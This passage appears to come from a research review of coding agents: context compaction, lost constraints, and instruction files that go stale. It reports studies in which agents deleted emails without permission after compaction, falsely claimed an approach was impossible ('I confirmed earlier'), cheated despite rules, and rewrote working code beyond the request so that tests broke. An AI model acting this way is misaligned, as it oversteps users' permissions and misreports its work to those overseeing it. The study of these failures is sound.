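Each model explored each codebase only once, all three codebases had the same architecture, and newer models have replaced these six. A written map may also understate what a model could work out if asked. For example, Gemini 3 Flash opened about 12 files and reported 11% of the imports, although the import lines were in the text it had read.

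### How compaction works

Twenty actions on files this small don't come close to filling a context window, but a long working session can. The harness then has to shorten the history, which is called compaction. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent sessions, found at least one compaction in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude sessions. Sessions with any compaction had 3.7 compactions on average.

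The usual method is to have a model summarize the session:

1. The harness counts the tokens in use and compares the total with a threshold, often 90–95% of the window.
2. When the total reaches the threshold, the harness asks a model to summarize the work so far.
3. The harness replaces the old history with the summary, sometimes keeping the most recent messages as they were.
4. The agent continues from there, and the next compaction summarizes the summary along with whatever has happened since.

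Masking is simpler and doesn't need a model. OpenCode keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output, and replaces older output with a short placeholder. The agent can still see that it opened `registry.py`, but not what the file contained. OpenCode summarizes the session only if masking doesn't free enough space.

Harnesses apply these methods differently. Rombaut found that Gemini CLI prompts the model to check its summary for lost information, while Cline lets the model decide when to compact. The minimal harness mini-swe-agent uses none of these methods and crashes when the context window is full. *AutoCompact* (2026) trained a model to choose when to compact and what to keep, which improved its results on two coding benchmarks.

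After compaction, Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file and the agent's saved notes from disk, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It also rereads up to five files the agent had used, starting with the most recently modified, but for any file over 5,000 tokens it restores only the path. Instructions for a particular subfolder return only when the agent next touches a matching file. In the order service, the agent might have read `pipeline_config.json` an hour ago without changing it, then used several files that were modified more recently. The configuration file may then not be among the five.

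*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that a summary has to be written before anyone knows what the agent will need next. The agent can reread a file if it detects that something is missing, but a good summary can make that less likely. *CliffCompaction* (2026) argues that when most of a summary is right, the model treats it as complete and doesn't go back to the code.

### What summaries leave out

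*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested compaction on tasks that take hours, such as rebuilding a command-line program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to this threshold. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, it scored 0.38 with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

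The researchers compared an ordinary summary with four variations:

- also masking old tool output
- saving the full history to a file that the agent could open later
- removing the model's reasoning before summarizing
- having a smaller model write the summary

None of these did better than the ordinary summary. Removing the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, and using the smaller model lowered it by the same amount.

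The stronger models probably coped well because their work was on disk, where they could reread it, but the task's rules were only in the conversation. The prompt for rebuilding a program contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the harness's instructions were to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The omissions don't explain why agents started cheating, because in these runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

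Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed omitted 19% of these instructions. They omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If a developer had said "add the check, but don't touch the tests", the summary would have been much more likely to omit the second part than the first.

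*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much heavier losses. The researchers took long histories and inserted instructions about how to work, and on average only 17% of the instructions survived compaction. Most of the summaries came from fairly weak models, and many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together, so the result probably overstates the losses in normal use. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints the researchers took from real GitHub issues and the coding sessions that followed.

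They also tested whether losing an instruction changes what an agent does. An agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but wait for permission before deleting any. It deleted none in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted some without permission in 30 of the 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13. A separate program that collected such constraints and attached them to the summary preserved over 90% of them in the three main test scenarios.

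### A plan that didn't survive

Compaction can also make an agent abandon a good plan. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a session in which the user wanted to copy text from a terminal without stray line breaks. The agent, running the small model Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to intercept the terminal program's copy function and decided to use it. Compaction happened before the agent wrote any code. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

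The researchers restarted the session many times from just before that compaction and counted how often the agent carried out its original plan.

| Method | Runs that kept the plan |
| --- | --- |
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| TC, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word | 24 of 35 |
| Summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, which shortens the history by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |

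TC, Woolford's own method, removes tool output and reasoning, tells the agent what kinds of content are missing, and lets it search the full record. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which none of the three methods kept in the shortened context. But the messages TC kept showed what the agent had been investigating, and they often led it back to the same idea.

Of the 35 summaries, 26 described the approach as impossible, without qualification. Some agents then treated this as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed. With Qwen, a negative summary wasn't clearly linked to abandoning the plan, and several agents overcame one by rereading the code. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer model, every summary described the investigation as finished, and the agent abandoned the plan in all 20 runs. A version of TC without access to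 earlier reasoning kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs.

The researchers chose this single case because compaction had caused a problem, so the results don't show how often that happens. They do show that a summary can add a false claim about the code as well as omit a true one.

### Instructions that fade during a session

An agent can also stop following an instruction that is still in its context window. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function with a particular comment, and checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. Each additional function in a session was associated with 5.6% lower odds of including the comment. If an agent started at 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, then ten functions later the odds would be

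9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 5.1

or about 84%. The real decline wasn't this smooth. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three tasks that involved writing many functions. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and hadn't set out to test it.

As a conversation gets longer, agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested 12 models on a debugging scenario with three requirements and five prohibitions. As the conversation grew from 5 turns to 25, the models broke more of the prohibitions but continued to meet the requirements. A developer who sees the agent meeting the requirements could easily miss the broken prohibitions.

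One remedy is to repeat an instruction when it becomes relevant. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that agents often neglected their opening instructions after more than 15 tool calls, for example by not running the tests after an edit. Its harness detects signs of such problems and inserts a short reminder.

### Notes that carry mistakes into later sessions

Some agents save notes for future sessions. Among the 13 harnesses Rombaut studied, Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write its own standing instructions. Codex does this in the background, using one model to extract memories from recent sessions and another to combine them. Five of the harnesses, including OpenHands, save nothing the agent has learned.

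Notes can spare an agent from rediscovering how a project works, but they can also preserve a mistake. Suppose the agent working on the order service adds the new check to `stages/check_amount.py`, sees that file's tests pass and saves a note that "amount checks are in `stages/check_amount.py`". The next session starts with that note, which doesn't record that the claim is based on a single text search, so the agent has even less reason to open the configuration file.

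The note may also carry more authority than the evidence it came from. Cline and Gemini CLI load saved notes into the system prompt, the highest level of the instruction hierarchy. A guess the agent made from tool output, which ranks lowest, can therefore become a standing instruction in the next session.

Zhou and colleagues warn that even a successful fix can produce a memory that generalizes too far. Saving a memory early makes it available sooner but leaves less time to test it. Researchers would have to compare the same agent with and without memories on new tasks to find out whether the memories help, but most evaluations still cover one task at a time.

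### Training agents to check their predictions

An agent could catch some of its mistakes by predicting what an action will do and comparing the prediction with the result. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to do this. Before each action, the model writes a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast and a decision about whether to trust the forecast. It forecasts whether the command will finish without an error and, if the action runs a test, whether the test will pass. The harness then runs the action and checks the forecast against the result.

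In training, the model first learns the format from recorded sessions in which the researchers filled in the forecasts using the actual results. It then attempts tasks itself and learns from whether it solved the task, whether its forecasts were right, and whether it was right to trust them.

When an action runs a test with a clear result, a trusted forecast earns a reward of α if it is correct and a penalty of γ if it is wrong. For a forecast with probability p of being correct, the expected reward from trusting it is

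p × α − (1 − p) × γ

The researchers choose a target accuracy q and set γ = α × q / (1 − q), which makes the expected reward positive only when p is greater than q. With a target of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong forecast is three times the reward for a correct one. The model also receives a small penalty when it declines to trust a forecast, so it can't avoid penalties by always declining.

This training raised the score of Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, from 25.0% to 57.2%. A model with comparable training but no forecasts reached about 51%, so forecasting accounts for only about 6 of the 32 points gained. Forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69% during the second stage. When the trained model predicts that an action will fail, or has low confidence in its forecast, it can propose several alternatives and run the one with the best forecast.

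Ge and colleagues note that nothing checks the one-sentence summary, so it receives no direct training signal in the second stage. A model can therefore make a correct forecast from a wrong picture of the code. In the order service, for example, an agent that edited the wrong `check_amount.py` could correctly predict that the file's tests would pass.

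## Instruction files: how they reach the agent and whether they help

A developer who knows where an agent is likely to go wrong can write that down in advance, usually in an instruction file. `AGENTS.md` is an open format that Codex and several other agents read, and `CLAUDE.md` is Claude Code's own version.

Claude Code also has two kinds of file for instructions that matter only some of the time. Rule files go in the `.claude/rules` folder and can list the paths they apply to. A rule for the order service's `stages` folder, for example, would load only when the agent opened a file there. For a skill, such as instructions for publishing a release, the opening context includes only a one-line description. The full text loads when the user invokes the skill or the model decides it's relevant. Codex also has skills.

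### How harnesses find and combine the files

The table compares Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code with OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loading order | The organization's file, the user's own file, then project files from the top folder down to the one where the session starts | The user's own file, then project files from the project's root down to the folder where the session starts |
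| Files in folders below the starting one | Load when the agent reads or edits another file in that folder | Don't load |
| When two files conflict | The model may follow either | The file closer to the starting folder should take priority |
| Size limit | 4 MiB per file, with a recommended maximum of 200 lines | 32 KiB for the combined files, unless the user raises it |

Neither harness removes an instruction when a later file contradicts it. OpenAI describes the closer file as overriding the earlier one, but it does so only by appearing later in the prompt, so the model receives both instructions and could follow either. The one real override in Codex is a file called `AGENTS.override.md`, which the harness loads instead of the `AGENTS.md` in the same folder.

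Under these rules, an agent can miss instructions without the developer noticing. By default, Claude Code reads a project's `AGENTS.md` only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md` in the starting folder or above it. A private `CLAUDE.local.md` also counts as a `CLAUDE.md`, so adding one for personal notes stops Claude Code from loading the team's `AGENTS.md`.

Size limits can have a similar effect. Codex adds project files from the root down until it reaches 32 KiB, so a very long root file can leave no room for the one closest to the work. Claude Code's 4 MiB limit hardly matters, because at four characters per token, a file that size would fill a million-token window. Files that load partway through a session have a smaller limit. Anthropic's newer models with a million-token window receive at most 150,000 characters of such a file, with a note to read the rest.

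If the order service's `legacy` folder had its own `AGENTS.md` warning that some of the old stages are still in use, Codex wouldn't load it in a session that started in the root folder. Claude Code would load it once the agent opened a file in `legacy`, but the agents that most need the warning, those that never open the folder, wouldn't see it.

### What the model receives

Claude Code and Codex both deliver instruction files in the user role, whereas source code reaches the model as tool output. Claude Code adds an introduction that includes the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written", which Xu and Wu (2026) reproduce in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. Codex adds only a heading with the project's path and tags marking the text as instructions.

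In the order service, the model would receive these three pieces of text:

| Text | How it arrives |
| --- | --- |
| The line in `AGENTS.md` that lists the old test folder | User message, marked as instructions |
| "reject orders with a negative total" | User message |
| The list of stages in `pipeline_config.json` | Tool output, if the agent opens the file |

A line in an instruction file therefore ranks above the code it describes, even when the line is wrong.

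A higher rank doesn't guarantee that the model will follow an instruction. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model decides. OpenAI's *Customization* similarly recommends pairing `AGENTS.md` with automatic checks, such as linters and type checkers.

### What projects put in their files

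Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 public GitHub repositories in October 2026. All had at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and recent activity, and were written mainly in one of 13 programming languages. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in the root folder. The share was 59.6% among the 89 most popular repositories, and ranged from 13.0% for C projects to 40.8% for TypeScript projects. When a repository had both files, one usually just pointed to the other.

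The median project had 818 words of instructions, and a tenth of projects had more than 3,010. Zarzycki used language models to split the text into 341,852 statements and sort them. In the average repository, 53% of the statements were rules, 30% were descriptions of the project, and 18% were references such as commands and links. About three quarters of projects had rules on code conventions, and nearly as many had rules on building the software. Half had a rule about checking the work before declaring it done.

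Zarzycki also sorted 60 statements by hand and agreed with the models 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description. They agreed on its subject only 43–50% of the time, so the figures for particular subjects are rough.

Zarzycki found that 74% of the directives, a category that includes rules and permissions, came without a reason. An agent that reads "don't edit `legacy`" can't tell whether the code is dead, fragile or about to be moved, and the right response to an unusual request might depend on which.

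Developers don't always write these files themselves. In Claude Code and Codex, the `/init` command tells the agent to examine the repository and draft one. About 16% of the projects' instructions had traces of such a command. This is probably an undercount, because Claude Code's command leaves a recognizable opening line but some other tools leave no trace. Developers had edited about four in five of the instruction sets after creating them.

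*Agent READMEs* (2025), an earlier study of 2,303 instruction files, found that they were generally long and hard to read, and had more guidance on building working code than on building it well.

### Success and cost with and without a file

Gloaguen and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, tested whether instruction files help agents complete real tasks. They used 138 tasks of their own, from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of GitHub issues from 11 popular Python projects without such files. Each of four agents attempted every task once without an instruction file and once with a file generated by that agent's recommended method. The agents attempted the 138 tasks a third time with the developers' file, bringing the total to about 4,000 runs.

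Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the 138 tasks. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. For the developer-written files, p was 0.21, which means if the files had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

The developer-written files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so the result is less convincing than it would be alone.

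The effect on cost was clearer. The table gives the average cost and number of steps per task on the 138 tasks.

| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developer-written file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15, 40.7 steps | $1.33, 46.5 steps | $1.30, 45.3 steps |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | $0.38, 12.1 steps | $0.57, 13.1 steps | $0.54, 13.6 steps |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18, 40.6 steps | $0.20, 46.9 steps | $0.19, 46.6 steps |
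| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13, 31.5 steps | $0.15, 34.2 steps | $0.15, 32.8 steps |

The average cost across the four agents rose by 23% with a generated file and about 19% with a developer-written one. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files raised it by 20%. The developers' files averaged only 641 words, so resending them at every step probably explains little of the increase, most of which seems to come from the agents doing extra work.

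### Why overviews didn't help

The agents didn't ignore the files, so that can't explain the lack of improvement. They used the Python package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more files when they had an instruction file. GPT-5.2 used about 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files, which suggests that the extra instructions made the tasks harder.

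The files were much less useful as guides to the code. Eight of the 12 developer-written files contained an overview of the codebase, as did nearly all the generated files except those by GPT-5.1 mini. Gloaguen and colleagues counted how many steps each agent took to reach any file that the correct solution changes. The overviews didn't meaningfully reduce this number for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps because it searched for and read the instruction files, sometimes repeatedly, although their contents were already in its context window.

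An overview mostly repeats what an agent can find with a directory listing and a few searches. It also has to be useful for every task, so it can describe what each folder is for but not which files matter for the current request. In the order service, an overview could reasonably say "`stages` contains the processing stages", but that line would lead the agent to the wrong `check_amount.py`.

Even a list of exactly the right files may not help much. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) gave agents the names of the files that the correct solution changes, and Claude Code's success rate rose only from 38.6% to 39.9%. With the list, the agent solved 120 tasks it had previously failed but failed 113 it had previously solved. It often treated the list as a reason to edit files that didn't need changing, and the list didn't show which line to change or how. Some of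 the changes in which tasks it solved may be ordinary variation between runs, and hardware projects may differ from other software. Still, the result suggests that finding the right file is often not the main obstacle.

### A smaller test with newer models

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in July with newer models and 17 tasks from three Python repositories. Agents worked with no instructions, with the full `AGENTS.md` in the prompt, or with a folder of wiki pages they could consult. Each agent attempted each task three times per condition, which gave 288 usable runs. The table gives the share of runs that passed all the tests.

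| Agent | No instructions | Full `AGENTS.md` | Wiki pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri estimates that any effect on success was below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. An effect within those limits could still be large enough to matter. In Khatri's simulations, an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

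The study is more useful for its account of why agents failed. Khatri examined runs that failed only one to four tests, where a missing fact could most easily have made the difference. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a request to fail and then retried. In another, the agent knew the rule for rejecting certain arguments but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri describes these as failures of skill, not knowledge. The conclusion rests on four failures, though, and the instruction files weren't written for these tasks.

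One warning in an instruction file seemed to change an agent's behavior. The file for `opshin`, a compiler, warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average duration fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. These results come from only five tasks and weren't statistically significant, but the warning is something an agent can't easily learn from reading code.

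### Two studies that found benefits

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small changes from 10 repositories, with and without the project's `AGENTS.md`. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds (29%), and the median number of output tokens fell by 17%. But the median number of input tokens, which make up most of an agent's usage, rose by 3%, though this wasn't significant. The researchers didn't test whether the changes worked, but they inspected 50 to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt.

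Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, did find an improvement in success, with a file that they had refined by testing it. They started with a short generated file that combined a summary of the code's structure with generic advice. Then they repeated these steps three to five times:

1. A model invents ten bug-fixing tasks for the repository.
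2. It attempts each task in a single response, using the current file.
3. It assesses each attempt against the expected behavior.
4. It revises the file to address the failures, keeping it under 3,000 characters.

In tests on SWE-bench Verified with the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent solved an average of 25.5% of tasks with no instruction file, 28.3% with the starting file and 33.0% with the refined one over four trials. The refined file's advantage over both the starting file and no file was statistically significant.

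The share of tasks on which the agent produced a patch that the benchmark could evaluate was 14.5 percentage points higher with the refined file than with no file. In every condition, about 59% of these patches were correct. Shepard and Albrecht conclude that the file helps the agent reach the right code but doesn't improve the changes it makes there. But only 30% of the lines that refinement added were about the code's structure. Another 47% were about procedure, such as noting the name of a failing test before fixing it, and the rest were checks on the quality of the work. Some of the gain could therefore come from the agent working more methodically and finishing more often.

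### Why the results differ

Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens, so their results don't conflict with the finding that success rates stayed about the same. The results on effort are harder to reconcile. Lulla and colleagues found that Codex produced less output with an instruction file, while Gloaguen and colleagues, using a closely related model, found that it reasoned more and cost more.

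Task size is one possible reason. Lulla and colleagues chose only changes of up to 100 lines in up to five files, and any searching that an instruction file saves is a larger share of the work on a small task. But the changes in the 138 tasks averaged only 119 lines, so size probably doesn't explain everything. Lulla and colleagues also selected instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose, so their files may have been better.

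Khatri's results show that a task can be borderline for one agent and hopeless for another, which could matter when comparing small studies. Khatri suggests that the two studies used tasks that were informative for different agents, because one tested Codex and the other tested Claude. This misdescribes the studies, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex with two models.

Shepard and Albrecht's positive result may depend on how little text their agent could read at once. They limited the context window to 16,000 tokens and cut the output of each command to about 3,000 characters. Searching in the wrong places quickly fills a window that small, so a few hundred words of good directions help such an agent more than they help one with a million-token window. The way they produced the file may also matter, because each revision addressed an observed failure, whereas an `/init` command summarizes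 the repository without testing whether the summary helps. Nobody has tested refined files like these on a frontier agent with a large window.

Gloaguen and colleagues, Khatri, and Shepard and Albrecht used only tasks from Python projects, and models are well trained on Python. None of the experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

On the current evidence, instruction files are best used for facts and requirements that the agent wouldn't discover for itself. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting human-written files to instructions that aren't already in the project's other documentation. Anthropic's documentation suggests including the project's layout, but the `/doctor` command in its own Claude Code proposes cutting directory layouts and architecture overviews from the file and keeping pitfalls, reasons and unusual conventions.

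For the order service, that would mean replacing a description of the folders with one line: "`pipeline_config.json` decides which stages run, and some are in `legacy`." None of these experiments tested a file written to supply a specific fact the agent would otherwise miss, so it is still unknown how much such a line would help.

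## When the instruction file and the code disagree

In the order service, `AGENTS.md` still lists the old test folder. This is a stale instruction, a line that was correct until somebody changed the code. An agent working there can now find two different locations for the tests, one in the instruction file and one in the repository. How much harm this does depends on which location the agent uses and, if it uses the old one, whether the mistake shows up.

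### How often the files are wrong

Published estimates run from about 1% to 23%, mostly because they count different things.

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran a checker built for README files on the instruction files of 356 public repositories. The checker picks out anything that looks like the name of a function, file or other piece of code and searches for it in two versions of the repository, the one from the day the instruction file first appeared and the current one. A name found only in the earlier version counts as stale. The checker found at least one stale name in 82 repositories (23.0%), but only 230 of the 18,048 references were stale (1.27%).

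Both figures can be right because an instruction file usually contains many references. The average was about 51 per repository. If each one had an independent 1.27% chance of being stale, the share of repositories with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0127)⁵¹ ≈ 0.48

The actual share was about half that, partly because stale references cluster. One repository had 20 of them.

Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that such a checker can work, not as a precise estimate. When one of them inspected 50 of the flagged references, only 32 were genuine. But the checker also misses any reference that developers added to the file after its first version.

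Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, counted single claims. They collected 41,090 mentions of a file or folder from the instruction files of 3,346 projects and couldn't find 5.3% of the paths. Many of these were placeholders, examples or files that the software generates later. In a sample of 180 missing paths, 76 (42%) were real errors, so the estimated error rate is

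0.053 × 0.42 ≈ 0.022

or 2.2%. The same method gave 3.5% for the projects' READMEs, which Ghimire and Damian consider similar. Counted by project, their result looks much more like the 23.0%, since 28% of projects had at least one missing path before any correction for false alarms.

An estimated 56% of these errors were there from the start, such as references to folders in a planned layout that nobody built. When a correct path later went out of date, developers fixed the line in 61% of cases, most often in the same commit that moved the code. The lines they hadn't fixed by the end of the study had been wrong for a median of 59 days. The study followed the typical file for only 67 days, so more lines may go stale over a longer period.

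Large teams miss outdated instructions too. Xu and Wu found that for 24 days, an `AGENTS.md` file in Codex's own repository included an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

Rules about the code's structure were much less accurate than paths. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which others or use a particular library. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written. The offending code was usually older than the project's first instruction file. Some of these rules describe a goal, such as one project's rule against importing MUI, a library of interface components that the team is removing. The code had 132 such imports when the team wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study.

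### Which one agents follow

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for reporting progress while every module used `logging`. Each project had working code, passing tests and a request for a new feature that didn't mention conventions. Writing the feature required four or five choices between the file's conventions and the code's. Across the projects, there were 16 kinds of choice. Each kind appeared in both directions, such as `print` in the file and `logging` in the code, or the reverse, so that a model's own preference for `logging` would not favor either the file or the code.

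Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each attempted every project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in total. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file contained no advice on conflicts between documentation and code. In the other, it contained one sentence telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the two disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply.

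Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the stale file and 4.2% matched the code. With it, 91.4% matched the code.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
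| Runs in which all tests passed | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

In nearly every run without the sentence, Claude Code told the user that the code and the file disagreed, so the problem isn't a failure to read the code. It still followed the file in most of its choices, and in one reply it described the existing modules as going against `CLAUDE.md`, as if the code needed correcting.

Codex sometimes acted on that view. Asked for one small feature, it changed working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20. In one project, a class listed the columns of a task board. Codex replaced the class with plain text constants, so the original tests could no longer import it.

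### Does the instruction hierarchy explain it?

Xu and Wu think agents follow stale instruction files because the files outrank the code. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" reads as a command, although it began as a description of how the team wrote its code. It arrives as part of a user message, which outranks the tool output that contains the code. As this explanation predicts, agents followed a stale line even after noticing the conflict, and a higher-ranking statement in favor of the code reversed the outcome. Claude Code introduces instruction files forcefully and Codex doesn't, yet Codex followed the file more often, so the introduction can't be the main reason.

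These results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. The conflicting rule was always in the instruction file and the convention was always in the code, so the experiment never varied how a given text reached the model. The success of the added sentence is also weak evidence, because a model that simply follows instructions would obey it too.

The hierarchy also may not apply here. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as a way to choose between conflicting instructions, but a module that uses `logging` contains no instruction to do so. The agent might follow the instruction file because it is the only explicit statement on the subject, whatever its rank.

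An earlier study, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), points in that direction. It put ten coding rules in a file called `STYLE.md` and had the existing code contradict four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the written rule wherever the two disagreed, even when the rule was plainly worse than what the code did. One such rule was to store money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. Harnesses don't normally load `STYLE.md` automatically, so the agents presumably opened it the same way they opened the code. If so, they preferred the written rule even though it had the same rank as the code.

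This isn't a conclusive refutation, because the tasks told agents to reread `STYLE.md`, which may have given the file the same authority as the request. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading determines if agents follow the instruction file or the code.

A follow-up experiment suggests that code is a weak guide for agents even when nothing contradicts it. The experiment had three conditions with ten trials each, and measured how often the agents wrote the better of two forms.

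| What the agent had | Better form chosen |
| --- | --- |
| A written standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No written standard, only code that used the better form | 33% |
| A written standard that specified the worse form | 0% |

Even with no competing standard, the example of the existing code led to the better form only a third of the time. Agents in Xu and Wu's projects might therefore often have departed from the code even without a stale line, but Xu and Wu didn't test that condition.

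The best support for the hierarchy comes from *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), which placed conflicting rules in different parts of an agent's opening context. Across nine older models, agents followed rules in system prompts, project instruction files and user requests more often than rules in tool and skill descriptions, so where a rule appears clearly matters. But the experiment included neither tool output nor code, and the system prompt tied with project instruction files and user requests, whereas a strict hierarchy would have put it first.

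Whether an agent follows a rule also depends on what the rule says. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code followed the stale file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money and how to handle configuration. It would not have made these exceptions if it had decided by rank alone.

None of these studies ran a direct test, which would put the same line in `AGENTS.md` for half of the runs and in an ordinary file that the agent opens for the other half. For now, the safest reading is that agents prefer explicit written rules to examples, and that giving a rule as an instruction probably strengthens that preference.

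### When following the code is the wrong answer

The added sentence is an attractive remedy whatever the reason it works. A user writes it once and it applies to every project, and nobody has to find the stale line first. It also prompts the agent to report the conflicts it finds, which gives the team a list of lines to correct. And it tells the agent how to settle a disagreement, which is more useful than one more convention in a file that may already contradict itself.

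The weakness of the added sentence is that it always favors the code. That suits Xu and Wu's projects, where the instruction file was out of date every time. But in the project that is removing MUI, the instruction file is right, and an agent with the added sentence would have good reason to import MUI again, since dozens of existing files do. In a project like that, the team wants the agent to follow the written rule, as agents usually do, without also starting to rewrite the old code.

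An agent can't easily tell a stale convention from an unfinished migration, because in both cases the code doesn't match the instruction file. Ghimire and Damian found rules that the code had broken from the start, and most of those rules gave no sign that they described a goal. They recommend that developers state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the order service, such a line might read: "New stages go in `stages`. Some old ones in `legacy` still run, and we are replacing them." This leaves the agent little to guess, because it explains both the rule and the code that breaks it.

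Anthropic's help pages advise leaving out "aspirational rules the team does not actually follow". That makes sense for a rule everybody ignores, but during a migration, omitting the rule would leave the agent to infer the new convention from code that mostly uses the old one.

Giving the code precedence also assumes the agent has the current code. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes a test in which an agent read a shop's configuration file and saw that orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When they asked about an order of 60, the agent said the order didn't qualify. Its context window still contained the old file contents, and nothing marked them as out of date. Claude Code's notes about files that have changed on disk address this problem, but not every harness has them.

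### A test command that runs no tests

A wrong convention in the instruction file is hard for an agent to detect because code that follows it usually works. For example, a `print` call works even if the rest of the project doesn't use `print`. A wrong path is easier to detect because it fails when the agent uses it.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three stale lines from real projects. The first was a command for running a group of tests in pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python code. The team had moved the tests to another folder in July 2026, but the line survived two later edits of the instruction file, much like the line in the order service. The second gave the old location of a file in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models. The third named a folder that had moved, as part of a procedure for adding a component to aghub, a project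 written in Rust.

The researchers planted 22 small bugs in these projects and had Claude Code fix each one with the line left stale, corrected or removed. They used two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and repeated each combination five to seven times, giving 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Line in the instruction file | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
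| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

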